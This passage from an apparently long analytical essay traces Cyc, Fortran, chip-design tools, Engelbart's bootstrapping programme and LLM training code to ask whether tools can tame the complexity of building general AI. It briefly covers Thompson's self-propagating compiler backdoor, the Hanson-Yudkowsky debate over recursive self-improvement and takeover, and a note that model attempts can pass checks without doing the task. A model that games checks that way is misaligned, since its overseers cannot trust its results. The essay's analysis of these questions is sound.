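Most of Cyc's assertions, such as that parents love their children, are true by default but have exceptions. If an argument relies on six rules that each hold 99% of the time, and their exceptions are independent, all six hold about 94% of the time. A hundred such rules all hold only about 37% of the time, and Lenat and Marcus say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific arguments. For example, if Fred is a Spaniard, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Spanish at home. If he also lives in Vitoria, where the example assumes most people speak Basque at home, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque.

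Every assertion also belongs to one or more contexts, which keep contradictory assertions apart. Cyc's Star Wars context can include several Jedi, while its real-world context includes the assertion that there are none. Contexts also make the collection easier to maintain. Thirty million assertions form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, any of which might conflict. If the assertions were spread evenly over 10,000 separate contexts, about the number of named contexts in Cyc, there would be 10,000 times fewer pairs within contexts. The actual reduction is smaller because contexts inherit assertions from one another. Programmers use the same kind of abstraction to divide up large programs.

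Speed was a harder problem. A general method of inference is extremely slow in a language as expressive as CycL, so the team wrote specialised reasoners for particular kinds of question. One stores in advance which places lie inside which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without searching for a chain of assertions. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general method as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. They turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

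### Forecasts and totals

In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Liu (2025), in a history of the project that draws on archival research, puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

| | Assertions | Person-years | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat's minimum for completion, 1986 | 250,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
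| Lenat's count, 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Liu's total, 2025 | 30 million | 2,000 | 15,000 |

The team put in the amount of labour Lenat had called probable but didn't complete the system. By 1995 it had four times the forecast's minimum number of rules with a tenth of the minimum labour, so the forecast must have been wrong about how many rules would be enough, how much work each would take, or both. Lenat thought the exact number of assertions meant little, because one general rule can replace many specific ones. For instance, the rule that two kinds of living thing don't overlap unless one is a subtype of the other replaces about fifty million separate statements about the 10,000 most common kinds.

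With that caution, the last column still helps in judging premise 3, that tools don't raise the limit enough. Cyc's builders used Cyc to help build Cyc. One tool suggested how far to generalise a new assertion, and another pointed out existing assertions that seemed to contradict it. If the gains from such tools had compounded, each person's output should have risen steeply. But the team averaged 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. If productivity had doubled every six years, as Kurzweil estimated for software, the average over the following thirty years would have been about nine times the 1995 rate. This comparison may understate the gain, because later assertions may have been harder to write and the person-years include programming the reasoners. Even so, the figures show no sign that tools kept speeding up the work.

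Cyc's totals are also evidence against Turing's estimate. In 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 basic concepts. Identifying one of them takes about 17 binary digits, so an assertion that names five takes about 85, and 30 million such assertions take about 2.5 × 10⁹. That is two and a half times the storage Turing thought would be enough, and it took two thirds of the labour he estimated. But Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc was certainly worse at conversation than ChatGPT.

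### What Cyc could and could not do

Cyc could answer questions that no reference work covers, such as how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) presented it as ready for commercial use after 31 years. Cyc was most impressive where a long explanation was useful. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a causal chain behind each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. These chains also yielded further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check against the patients' records.

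But Cyc didn't start teaching itself. In 2023 its builders were still checking each assertion by hand, and Lenat and Marcus conceded that it often didn't understand English well enough, reason fast enough or know enough.

Outsiders had little opportunity to evaluate Cyc. Liu found no results on public benchmarks, and no sign that its known commercial uses needed more than standard methods larger companies also sold. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it himself. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, by Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), notes that neural networks and other methods have since made great progress on many of the uses Lenat planned for Cyc, including translation, speech recognition, and spelling and grammar correction. More than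 thirty researchers contributed to the paper, and most of them want a successor to Cyc, so they had no obvious reason to play down its achievements.

### Too little knowledge, the wrong representation or too much complexity

Perhaps Cyc never contained enough knowledge. This explanation is hard to refute, since anyone can blame any failure on a missing assertion, but a prediction that Lenat and colleagues made in 1985 helps to test it. Each new encyclopedia article then required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles once they had encoded a few thousand, which would make common sense a large but finite job. If the number didn't fall, they wrote, they might need a new way of organising the knowledge to keep it from exploding in size. The later totals don't give a count per article, and some of the growth was probably specialist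 knowledge for customers. Still, the thirtyfold increase after 1995 suggests that the job was not close to finished.

Lenat's original representation had flaws, but they can't explain why Cyc still fell short decades later, because the team had fixed many of them by then. The representation listed the properties of each thing under headings, and it struggled with simple sentences. "Grebes have small wings" could mean small compared with a metre rule, with other aquatic birds' wings or with the rest of the grebe. The team distinguished six such meanings and gave each its own heading. They later switched to logic, stopped attaching numerical probabilities to most assertions, and added contexts.

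The slowness of inference is better evidence against the representation. Lenat and Marcus wrote that the team had fallen into a trap by assuming that one language would be enough, because a fast general method of reasoning in it probably doesn't exist. The team got around this with 1,100 specialised reasoners. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and often wrote a new reasoner from the answer. Turing had warned that choosing which rule to apply next separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, and Cyc's builders had to write much of that skill by hand as well.

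Both explanations therefore lead to the third, that common sense is too complex for people to enter by hand. Rules needed exceptions, the exceptions needed exceptions, and new tasks often needed new reasoners. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. This effect is stronger than Brooks's law, which is only about late projects. However, the team changed Cyc's foundations and kept it running for four decades, while Lanier's account of legacy code might suggest that it would become too complex to maintain. Cyc is therefore stronger evidence of a limit on entering knowledge than of a limit on maintaining it.

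I find this third explanation the most convincing, but it rests on one project with one leader, who committed early to logic and used less than half the labour of OS/360. Cyc does show that intelligence, at least when people write it as explicit rules, looks more like a payroll system than like physics. This supports premise 1 only if people have to write those rules themselves, and most researchers instead let machines learn from data.

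### The case for Cyc

Defenders of Cyc now mostly argue that it helps people vouch for a system's behaviour. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, say that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, while Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each rule came from. Their examples of ChatGPT's mistakes come from 2023 models, but the point about explanations doesn't depend on them. When Cyc gives a wrong answer, somebody can find the faulty rule and correct it. However, a full record doesn't make the answer right, and a person checking a hundred-step argument has to read every step.

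Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches. Cyc could check a language model's claims, or generate billions of common-sense statements to train it on. The model could translate English into CycL, so that people would no longer have to. The Cyc team asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object. They hoped that Cyc could repair such errors more easily than translate the English itself.

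In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, an obituary, Marcus didn't expect Cyc to replace language models, but thought somebody still had to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it. Chaudhri and colleagues agree that there is still a need for knowledge people can inspect and verify. They accept that language models do very well on many tasks that require world knowledge, but the models' knowledge is implicit and comes without formal guarantees. For income tax calculations, where the rules are already available and errors are costly, they think curated rules work better. They also blame Cyc's restricted access for preventing a community from growing around it, and propose an open collection of knowledge modules with many contributors. That would spread the work, but the contributors would have to keep their modules consistent, which Cycorp found difficult even with a larger team in one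 place.

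## Earlier design tools: compilers, chip-design software and Engelbart's programme

Cyc's builders used each version of Cyc to help build the next, yet their output per person rose only by about half. Compilers and chip-design software have a much better record. Whole industries adopted them, and the programs and chips that people designed with them grew enormously. But this record counts against premise 3 only if the tools caused a good part of that growth, and their gains compound only if each tool makes the next one quicker or cheaper to build.

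### What Fortran automated

The first computers ran only machine instructions, each of which did something very small, such as adding two numbers or copying a result to a numbered place in memory. To evaluate a formula, a programmer had to break it into a long series of these instructions and remember where every intermediate result was. Fortran, a language IBM introduced in 1957 for its 704 computer, let the programmer write something close to the formula itself. A compiler, a program that translates code written for people into instructions a machine can run, then produced the steps and kept track of the intermediate results.

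John Backus, who led the IBM team, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that in 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Cheaper computers would increase the programmers' share of the bill. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) add in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that planning, writing and debugging the program took more than 90% of the time from start to finish. Working out a general plan for solving the problem was often a small job compared with coding it. In Brooks's terms, much of the work was accidental. The team aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been.

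A programmer who wanted one root of a quadratic equation could write a single line:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `SQRTF` takes a square root and `**` raises a number to a power. The compiler worked out the order of the operations and calculated `B/2.0` only once, although it appeared twice. It also squared the number by simple multiplication, because the general routine for powers was slower. For longer programs, it first produced instructions for an imaginary machine with plenty of index registers, the storage places that a computer uses to step through lists. It then analysed which parts of the program would follow which, and rewrote the instructions to fit the 704's three index registers. This is another example of abstraction, because the compiler dealt with the three registers and the programmer could ignore them.

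Backus and colleagues described a programmer who, after a one-day course and some time with the manual, programmed a job in four hours using 47 Fortran statements. The 704 took six minutes to turn them into about 1,000 instructions. The first run gave a wrong answer, but he found the mistake in one of his own statements, corrected it and got a working program. He thought coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

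IBM still describes Fortran as having cut a program from a thousand instructions to 47 statements, or about 21 instructions per statement. Backus (1958) reported in *Automatic Programming* that the average after a year of use was seven, about a third of that. He and his colleagues had also warned that a single job chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure of the system's usefulness.

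The costs are better evidence than the number of statements. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of programming both in Fortran and by hand. Its average cost per debugged instruction was about four times lower with Fortran, and the programs were about the same length and speed. Programming and debugging by hand usually made up half to three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. Dividing that part by four reduces the total by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.3, because the other costs stay the same, which is also the reasoning behind Brooks's bound.

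### Fortran and thinking machines

Backus wrote in 1958 that progress in mechanising thought would depend heavily on tools like Fortran, because the work requires "very large and complicated programs" almost by definition. His examples included a chess program and a geometry theorem prover. He expected the theorem prover to contain about 16,000 machine instructions, generated from 3,000 to 4,800 Fortran statements. Some of the people writing such programs felt the job would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with the complexities of machine code.

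Backus's compiler is a counterexample to "virtually impossible". It contained about 25,000 instructions, more than the geometry program, and his team had to write it without Fortran. It took them 18 person-years, or about 1,400 instructions per person-year. At that rate, the geometry program would have taken eleven or twelve person-years by hand, probably more than a research project could spend on an experiment that might fail. Fortran reduced the work enough to make such experiments practical, which matters for AI because researchers who don't know what will work need to try many programs.

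He also expected better methods for mechanising thought to lead in turn to better compilers, because choosing efficient instructions for a complicated task arguably takes thought. His 1958 argument is an early version of the compounding claim.

The second version of Fortran made it much easier to build on earlier work. A programmer could write a subprogram, give it a name and use that name in other programs as if it were part of the language. In Backus's example, one subprogram sets a list of numbers to zero, a second uses it to calculate a function, and a main program uses the second without mentioning the first. Programmers could compile each subprogram separately and keep it in a library, so fixing a mistake in one meant recompiling only that one.

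Backus called all this "automatic programming", though people were still doing the programming. The computer scientist David Parnas wrote in a 1985 essay on missile-defence software that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers currently had. Brooks quoted him approvingly a year later. Each higher-level language removes a layer of work, but people still have to decide what the program should do. On Parnas's account, a critic can therefore accept everything Backus reported and still hold premise 3. Answering the critic would require a tool that takes over some of those decisions.

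### How a compiler comes to compile itself

A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can write it in the language it translates. They need only one compiler from elsewhere to get started.

1. They write a simple compiler, A, in a language that the machine can already run. It can be slow, and it need cover only part of the new language.
2. They write a better compiler in that part of the new language. For now this is only text, called source code.
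3. They use A to translate the source code into a working compiler, B. It translates programs well, because the source code describes good methods of translation. But it runs slowly, because A translated it badly.
4. They use B to translate the same source code again. The result, C, follows the same methods as B and runs faster.
5. They use C to translate the source code once more. Since B and C follow the same methods, the result should be identical to C. If it isn't, something is wrong, so this makes a useful test.

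They can now throw A away. To add a feature to the language, they change the compiler's source code so that it can translate the feature, without using the feature in that code, and compile it with C. The new compiler can translate the feature, so they can use it when writing the next version. Tim Hart and Mike Levin did something similar at MIT in 1962. They wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, then used an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly, to run the compiler on its own source code.

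Self-compilation is probably the purest case of a tool that builds its own successor, but the speed gain stops after step 4. Repeating step 5 produces the same file every time. To improve the compiler further, somebody has to think of an improvement and change the source code. The new language helps them, since they write each version in a better language than the last. How much it helps depends on how much of the job is writing code rather than coming up with ideas about translation.

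The practice also makes compilers harder to trust. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). An attacker can alter a compiler to do two extra things. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way in, and when it compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations. The attacker can then remove every trace from the source code, because compiling the clean source with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler. Programmers can therefore understand every line they wrote and still be mistaken about what the program does.

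### From drawn transistors to written descriptions

Engineers designed the first microprocessors much as programmers had written machine code. They drew the shapes of transistors and wires by hand, at hundreds of times their actual size, and used the drawings to make the masks that print the pattern on a chip. Intel's 4004, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. If a designer can draw and check ten transistors a day, a chip of that size takes about one person-year. A million transistors take 400 person-years, and a billion take 400,000, which is eighty times the labour that went into OS/360.

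Chip designers escaped this in stages. Computers first took over the drawing and checked that no two wires were too close together. Designers then stopped drawing most transistors individually and used standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits. "Place and route" programs arranged and connected the cells. From the late 1980s, commercial logic synthesis programs could also choose the cells. Designers now used a language resembling a programming language to describe what a circuit should do.

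For example, a designer might write that an output should equal *a* when a signal *s* is 1, and should otherwise equal *b*. The synthesis program turns this into logic:

output = (*a* AND *s*) OR (*b* AND NOT *s*)

Synthesis is in effect a compiler for circuits. It looks for equivalent expressions that need fewer gates (the circuits that carry out operations such as AND and OR) or that give an answer sooner. It then picks cells from the factory's library, and the place and route program finds positions for them. If the designer changes the description, the programs can repeat this overnight.

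The 2025 blog post *AI coding* compares these tools with AI coding assistants and claims that the earlier tools "enabled creations of previously impossible complexity" rather than eliminating jobs. The claim is fair in the sense that nobody could have drawn a modern processor by hand in any reasonable time. However, transistor counts exaggerate how much the tools changed. Much of a chip is memory, which repeats one small design millions of times, and engineers could already copy a drawing before they had synthesis.

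### What the chip tools saved

The chip industry has tried to estimate how much money its design tools save. In 2001, its joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), estimated that designing a low-power chip for a handheld device cost about $15 million, and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993. The 2003 edition raised these estimates to $20 million and $630 million.

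The model behind these figures divides the number of logic gates in the design by the number one designer can complete in a year, then multiplies the result by the yearly cost of a designer and the designer's software. Each improvement in method raises the number of gates a designer can complete in a year.

| Year | Improvement | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
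| 1993 | Design teams do their own place and route | 5,600 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block through every stage | 9,100 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated set of layout tools | 91,000 |

To get the cost without the improvements, the model keeps productivity at 4,000. The ratio between the two costs is therefore 91,000 divided by 4,000, or about 23, whatever the size of the chip or the engineers' pay. The $342 million depends on the estimates in the last column, which were industry analysts' judgement, and nobody tested them by having two teams design the same chip, one with old methods and one with new.

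The $342 million figure comes from a model in which cost grows in proportion to size. It is too low in that it leaves out the extra coordination that a team 23 times as large would need. But it could also be too high, because designers without the new tools might have found other ways to save labour, such as filling more of the chip with memory. Most likely no company would have paid anything like that amount, and the chip would not have existed. It is therefore more natural to say that, for the same $15 million, the old methods would have produced a chip about a twenty-third of the size.

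In the table, reusing blocks accounts for a factor of about six in the gain, and having one engineer follow a block through every stage accounts for another 1.6. The two improvements in layout together account for only about 2.3. Designers at the starting point were already writing descriptions for synthesis, so the comparison leaves out the work that synthesis itself had saved. After that, by the industry's own estimate, designers gained more from reusing designs than from better design software. Libraries of ready-made code had a similar role in Kurzweil's account of software.

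### Engelbart's plan to build tools with tools

Compilers and chip-design tools improved piecemeal, in many companies and universities. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to make this kind of improvement deliberate. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a programme for using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. His employer and the US Air Force's research office jointly paid for the study, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute.

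Engelbart thought people could probably become more effective without becoming more intelligent. He treated a person, together with their tools, language, methods and training, as one system whose parts improve together. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. Writing became so slow and tiring that someone who had only such pencils would write less and probably think differently. He expected better tools to have the opposite effect. A machine that let writers move passages around quickly would save typing and also let them try several arrangements of an argument and keep the best one. This would make other methods worth inventing, so any single improvement could lead to a series of others.

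Engelbart planned to compound these gains through what he later called bootstrapping. His researchers would build tools for their own work, beginning with programming, and use each set to build the next. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in what people now call the "Mother of All Demos". Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* reports that when somebody asked him in 2010 how many of his ideas had been implemented, he answered, half-jokingly, "3.6%".

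### Why his group did not pull ahead

Hanson (2008), in *Engelbart as UberTool?*, used Engelbart's group as a test case in a debate about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. He imagined a company called UberTool that repeatedly uses its tools to improve its tools, until it can more or less take over the world. Engelbart had come closer than anyone to trying this. He understood the potential of computers very early, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. He never suggested that his group would take over anything, but if improvement by tools compounds rapidly, the group should at least have pulled far ahead of everyone else. However, its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools.

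Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use such tools. He doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that Engelbart had overestimated how much tools can help with the work of thinking. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their labour goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%. Writers still have to come up with good sentences and arguments, and nobody can observe or adjust how their brains do that.

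Yudkowsky measured compounding with a number *k*, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom may cause others to split. If an improvement of size *g* leads to a further one of size *kg*, which leads to one of size *k*²*g*, and so on, then for *k* below 1 the total is:

*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *k*)

If the first improvement is 50% and *k* is 0.2, the total is 62.5%, and nearly all of it comes in the first three rounds. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. His example of *k* near zero was a compiler that optimises its own source code, which is step 4 in the procedure for self-compilation. The compiler may become 50% faster, but only once, because speed doesn't make it better at finding improvements.

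Yudkowsky added that a small group makes very little of the technology it uses. Engelbart's team depended on other people for computer chips, electricity and most of its science. If a group produces 1% of the progress it relies on, making itself 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. He also thought Engelbart had designed for people like himself, who are rare. At Microsoft, 43 people contributed to the Windows Vista shutdown menu over more than a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

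Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers is only 10% more productive than one with 1950 equipment, even at making better computer tools. The challenge is fair, since the factor of ten in the typewriter example was an assumption and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading between the lines of a single paper. Fortran had also done far better than 2%. But Yudkowsky replied that even a large gain won't compound if it happens only once, and nothing about Fortran or Engelbart's group contradicts that.

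The two explanations fit together better than the debate suggests. If tools need thousands of small insights and can't supply them, a small group will stay behind the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky were really arguing about the future. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what Engelbart's team could not. Yudkowsky answered that a tool that is itself a mind could do the intellectual work that the mouse and the word processor left to people, and *k* might then exceed 1.

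One group's failure to get ahead of everyone else matters much less to whether people can build general AI at all. Premise 3 is about whether tools raise the limit enough for somebody to succeed. Engelbart's ideas did spread, and engineers now design every new processor on computers that contain earlier ones. Even if *k* is well below 1, engineers can still build steadily larger systems as long as new people and ideas keep starting rounds of improvement.

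### Harder tasks and a steady Moore's law

Hanson (1998) had made a related point ten years earlier in *Re: Challenge of Design Complexity*. He argued that computers and better communications had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had become harder as their aids improved.

Moore's law is already exponential, so "not accelerating" here means that the doubling time did not shorten. Suppose the number of doublings in a decade equals the engineers' total ability divided by the difficulty of each doubling. If better tools double the engineers' ability while the next doubling becomes twice as difficult, the pace stays the same. Without the tools it would have slowed, so a steady pace alone does not show that the tools were useless.

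Later evidence supports Hanson about difficulty. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of transistors now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That figure excludes the tools' contribution. If tools had also made each researcher five times as productive, a doubling would have become about ninety times as difficult. So the tools and the extra researchers together kept up with the rising difficulty, but the tools alone would probably have fallen behind.

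Yudkowsky objected at the time that Hanson's examples all involved roughly constant intelligence and no positive feedback. He was wrong about feedback in chip design, since better chips run better design software, though the effect was too weak to speed up the doublings of Moore's law. His point about intelligence is stronger. Tools changed what engineers could do in a day, but the engineers were little or no more intelligent than their predecessors. The steady pace of Moore's law is therefore good evidence about tools that humans use, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do the engineers' thinking.

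### Who gets the tools first

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes a programmer, posting on the LessWrong forum as HungryHobo, who used the history of tools to argue against a sudden takeoff. HungryHobo argued that whatever programmers could put into a near-human AI to help it write software is probably "already going to be part of the suites of tools" that human programmers use, so the AI would start with no special advantage over them.

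HungryHobo reasoned that programmers apply almost every new technique to their own work first, and would have very easy jobs by now if the systems they build had stayed the same size. Instead, their employers and customers ask for larger systems, and about the same share of projects fail, as Dijkstra had predicted. HungryHobo also argued that being made of software wouldn't by itself make an AI good at programming, just as having DNA in their cells doesn't make people experts in genetic engineering.

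In the same discussion, somebody objected that a computer has a much larger working memory than a person and never gets bored. An AI could read every line of a large program and note why each one is there, which a human programmer could do in principle but never would. Others replied that people can write narrower programs to do the boring jobs, and would probably have them before anyone built a human-level AI. Compilers and the programs that check chip layouts are examples. But a person still has to decide when to use such a tool and what to do with the result. A system that could also make those decisions would not have to wait for a person, and its owners could run as many copies as they had computers for.

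If HungryHobo is right, people who want to build general AI have some mild encouragement. They will do the last and hardest part of the work with tools nearly as capable as the thing they are trying to build, possibly including AI itself. But the argument depends on programmers writing an AI's abilities one at a time, in a form they can also use separately. They can do this with a routine for sorting lists or simplifying logic, but perhaps not with an ability that a system learns from data, which they may discover only after training the system.

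## Large language models: short programs and learned parameters

In a 2015 online discussion, a programmer doubted that ordinary software was a suitable way to build AI. Programmers still wrote software by typing text, much as someone might have used a typewriter 150 years earlier, and AI seemed to call for something more imaginative. Another participant replied that people don't type in most of the information in a modern AI system. They write a fairly short program that extracts it from millions of examples. The programmer attributed the misunderstanding to professional bias, explaining that someone who respects colleagues for handling complicated algorithms easily assumes that AI, as "the hardest programming problem", takes more of the same skill.

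Premise 1, that general AI needs a design of at least a certain complexity, is plausible largely because of the same assumption. Kurzweil had already answered Lanier by pointing to self-organising methods, but in 2001 those methods were used to recognise speech and printed letters. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can converse, translate and write programs, are a far better test.

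### One step of training

A language model predicts the next token, which is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers learned in training rather than written by programmers. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) contains the whole procedure for training and running such a model in 200 lines of Python code. Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, used it to train a model with 4,192 parameters on 32,000 first names. In this model, each letter is a token and one more token marks the beginning and end of a name, so there are 27 tokens in all.

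Suppose the next name in the list is "emma". One training step goes like this:

1. The program splits the name into tokens and adds the marker at both ends. This gives the model five predictions to make: the first letter, the three after it, and the end of the name.
2. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to all 27 tokens. The parameters start out random, so at first every token gets roughly 1/27.
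3. The program measures the error, called the loss, as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It averages this over the five predictions. If *p* is 1, the loss is 0, and if *p* is 1/27, the loss is about 3.3.
4. The program works backwards through the calculation to find each parameter's gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.
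5. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next name.

Karpathy illustrates the gradient with two numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and a loss *L* = *ab* + *a*, which comes to 8. If *a* rises slightly, *L* rises *b* + 1 = 4 times as much, and if *b* rises slightly, *L* rises *a* = 2 times as much. Subtracting a hundredth of each gradient from its number changes *a* to 1.96 and *b* to 2.98, which lowers *L* to about 7.80. Training a real model repeats this with billions of numbers. Nobody needs to know what any of them should be, because the gradient gives the direction to move each one.

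After 1,000 steps, which took about a minute on a laptop, the loss had fallen from 3.3 to about 2.37. The typical probability of the correct token had therefore risen from 1/27 to about 1/11. The model could produce plausible new names such as "karia" and "alerin". It had learned regularities in the list, such as that names rarely have three consonants in a row. Cyc's builders would have had to write these regularities down as rules.

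Predicting names takes little more than learning spelling patterns. But the next token in an encyclopedia article may depend on a fact, and the next token in a proof may depend on the argument so far, so a model that predicts such text well has to capture some of what the text is about. Companies then train the model further on selected conversations. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

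### Lines of code and numbers of parameters

An earlier program by Karpathy, *nanoGPT*, defines a model in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. It takes about four days on eight chips to reproduce the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The code is three times as long as microgpt's, and the model has 30,000 times as many parameters.

In microgpt, each layer contains 12*d*² parameters, where *d* is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. With one layer and *d* = 16, that makes 3,072 parameters, plus 1,120 in the tables for tokens and positions. GPT-2 has twelve layers and *d* = 768, so the same formula gives about 85 million parameters before the tables. A programmer can make that change by editing two numbers, the number of layers and *d*.

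A system for conversation needs more code, but still not much. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put Karpathy's version at around 8,000 lines, including code for the later stages of training and a web page for chatting with the model. Four hours of training costs about $100 and produces a model that can just about hold a conversation.

Z.ai's GLM-5, one of the largest models that anyone can download, has 744 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026). That is about 1.2 × 10¹³ binary digits, or 12,000 times the storage Turing thought would be enough for the imitation game. Sixty people each writing a thousand digits a day, the rate he assumed, would need about 550,000 years to write them. Such files probably contain a lot of redundancy, since companies often run models with a quarter as many digits per parameter and lose little quality. Writing a quarter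 as many digits would still take more than 100,000 years.

Microgpt also answers the objection that the short programs only look short because they rely on libraries. It uses nothing beyond Python itself, though this makes it slow. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion take part in processing any one token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection counts six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same formula, microgpt performs about three million operations a second if a name averages six letters. Reflection did the main part of Beam's training in 21.9 days, but at microgpt's rate the training would take roughly 36 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

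Karpathy describes what microgpt leaves out as "just efficiency". That suggests it is what Brooks called accidental complexity, which tools can remove, though no tool has removed it yet. A team still has to deal with it to train a large language model in a practical amount of time.

### What surrounds the training program

Google engineers had made this point before language models became large. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew the machine learning code as a small box among much larger ones for collecting data, checking it, managing machines and monitoring the results. They thought a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects ready-made packages to the rest of the system. They also warned that "changing anything changes everything", because if engineers alter one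 of a model's inputs, training may change how the model uses all the others. Abstraction therefore limits the effects of a change much less than it does in ordinary software.

Beam is a recent example. Its builders had separate procedures for selecting web pages, computer code and scientific documents, and for removing duplicates and test questions from the training data. Earlier, O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* had reported that labelling and cleaning data were still hard to automate, while automating data collection and model generation had become much easier.

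Some of Beam's design had nothing to do with intelligence. The engineers halved the size of one component after finding that a library gave incorrect results at the original size on their new chips. They also replaced another library's version of a simple rescaling operation because it occupied parts of the chip needed for communication. The replacement cut the time per step by 10%. Both changes are examples of what Brooks called conformity.

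Theory doesn't determine the other design choices either. Reflection tests a proposed change on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters and adopts it if the improvement seems likely to continue at full size. Speed is harder to predict from small tests. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that engineers training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, increased the number of machines from 16 to 60. Throughput, presumably per chip, fell from 5,500 tokens a second to 4,267, and they had to rearrange how the machines shared the work.

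Reinforcement learning also requires engineers to build environments where a model can practise. Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts at tasks on about 10,500 chips over four weeks. Many tasks need a sandbox, a disposable simulated computer in which the model can, for example, try to repair a program. The engineers needed sandboxes faster than the control software of one cluster could create them, so they spread the sandboxes over more than twenty clusters. At first, the software that isolated the sandboxes didn't behave exactly like the Linux operating system, which caused subtle errors in some tasks. If a correct solution fails because of an error like this, training pushes the model away from that solution.

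Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. Where Reflection enabled it, a second model reviewed attempts that had passed the automatic checks and could overrule those checks, presumably because the engineers knew that an attempt can pass a check without doing the task. Karpathy wrote in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0* that training can replace hand-writing wherever people can't see how to write a program but can repeatedly evaluate how well one performs. Some of the essential work has therefore moved from writing the program to specifying what it should achieve, which Brooks already considered the hardest part.

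### Keeping thousands of chips running

The chips in a large training run work in step and constantly exchange results, so one broken machine can stop them all. If each of *N* parts fails once every *T* hours on average, something fails about every *T*/*N* hours. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a network link that lasts five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the first link would fail after about 26 minutes.

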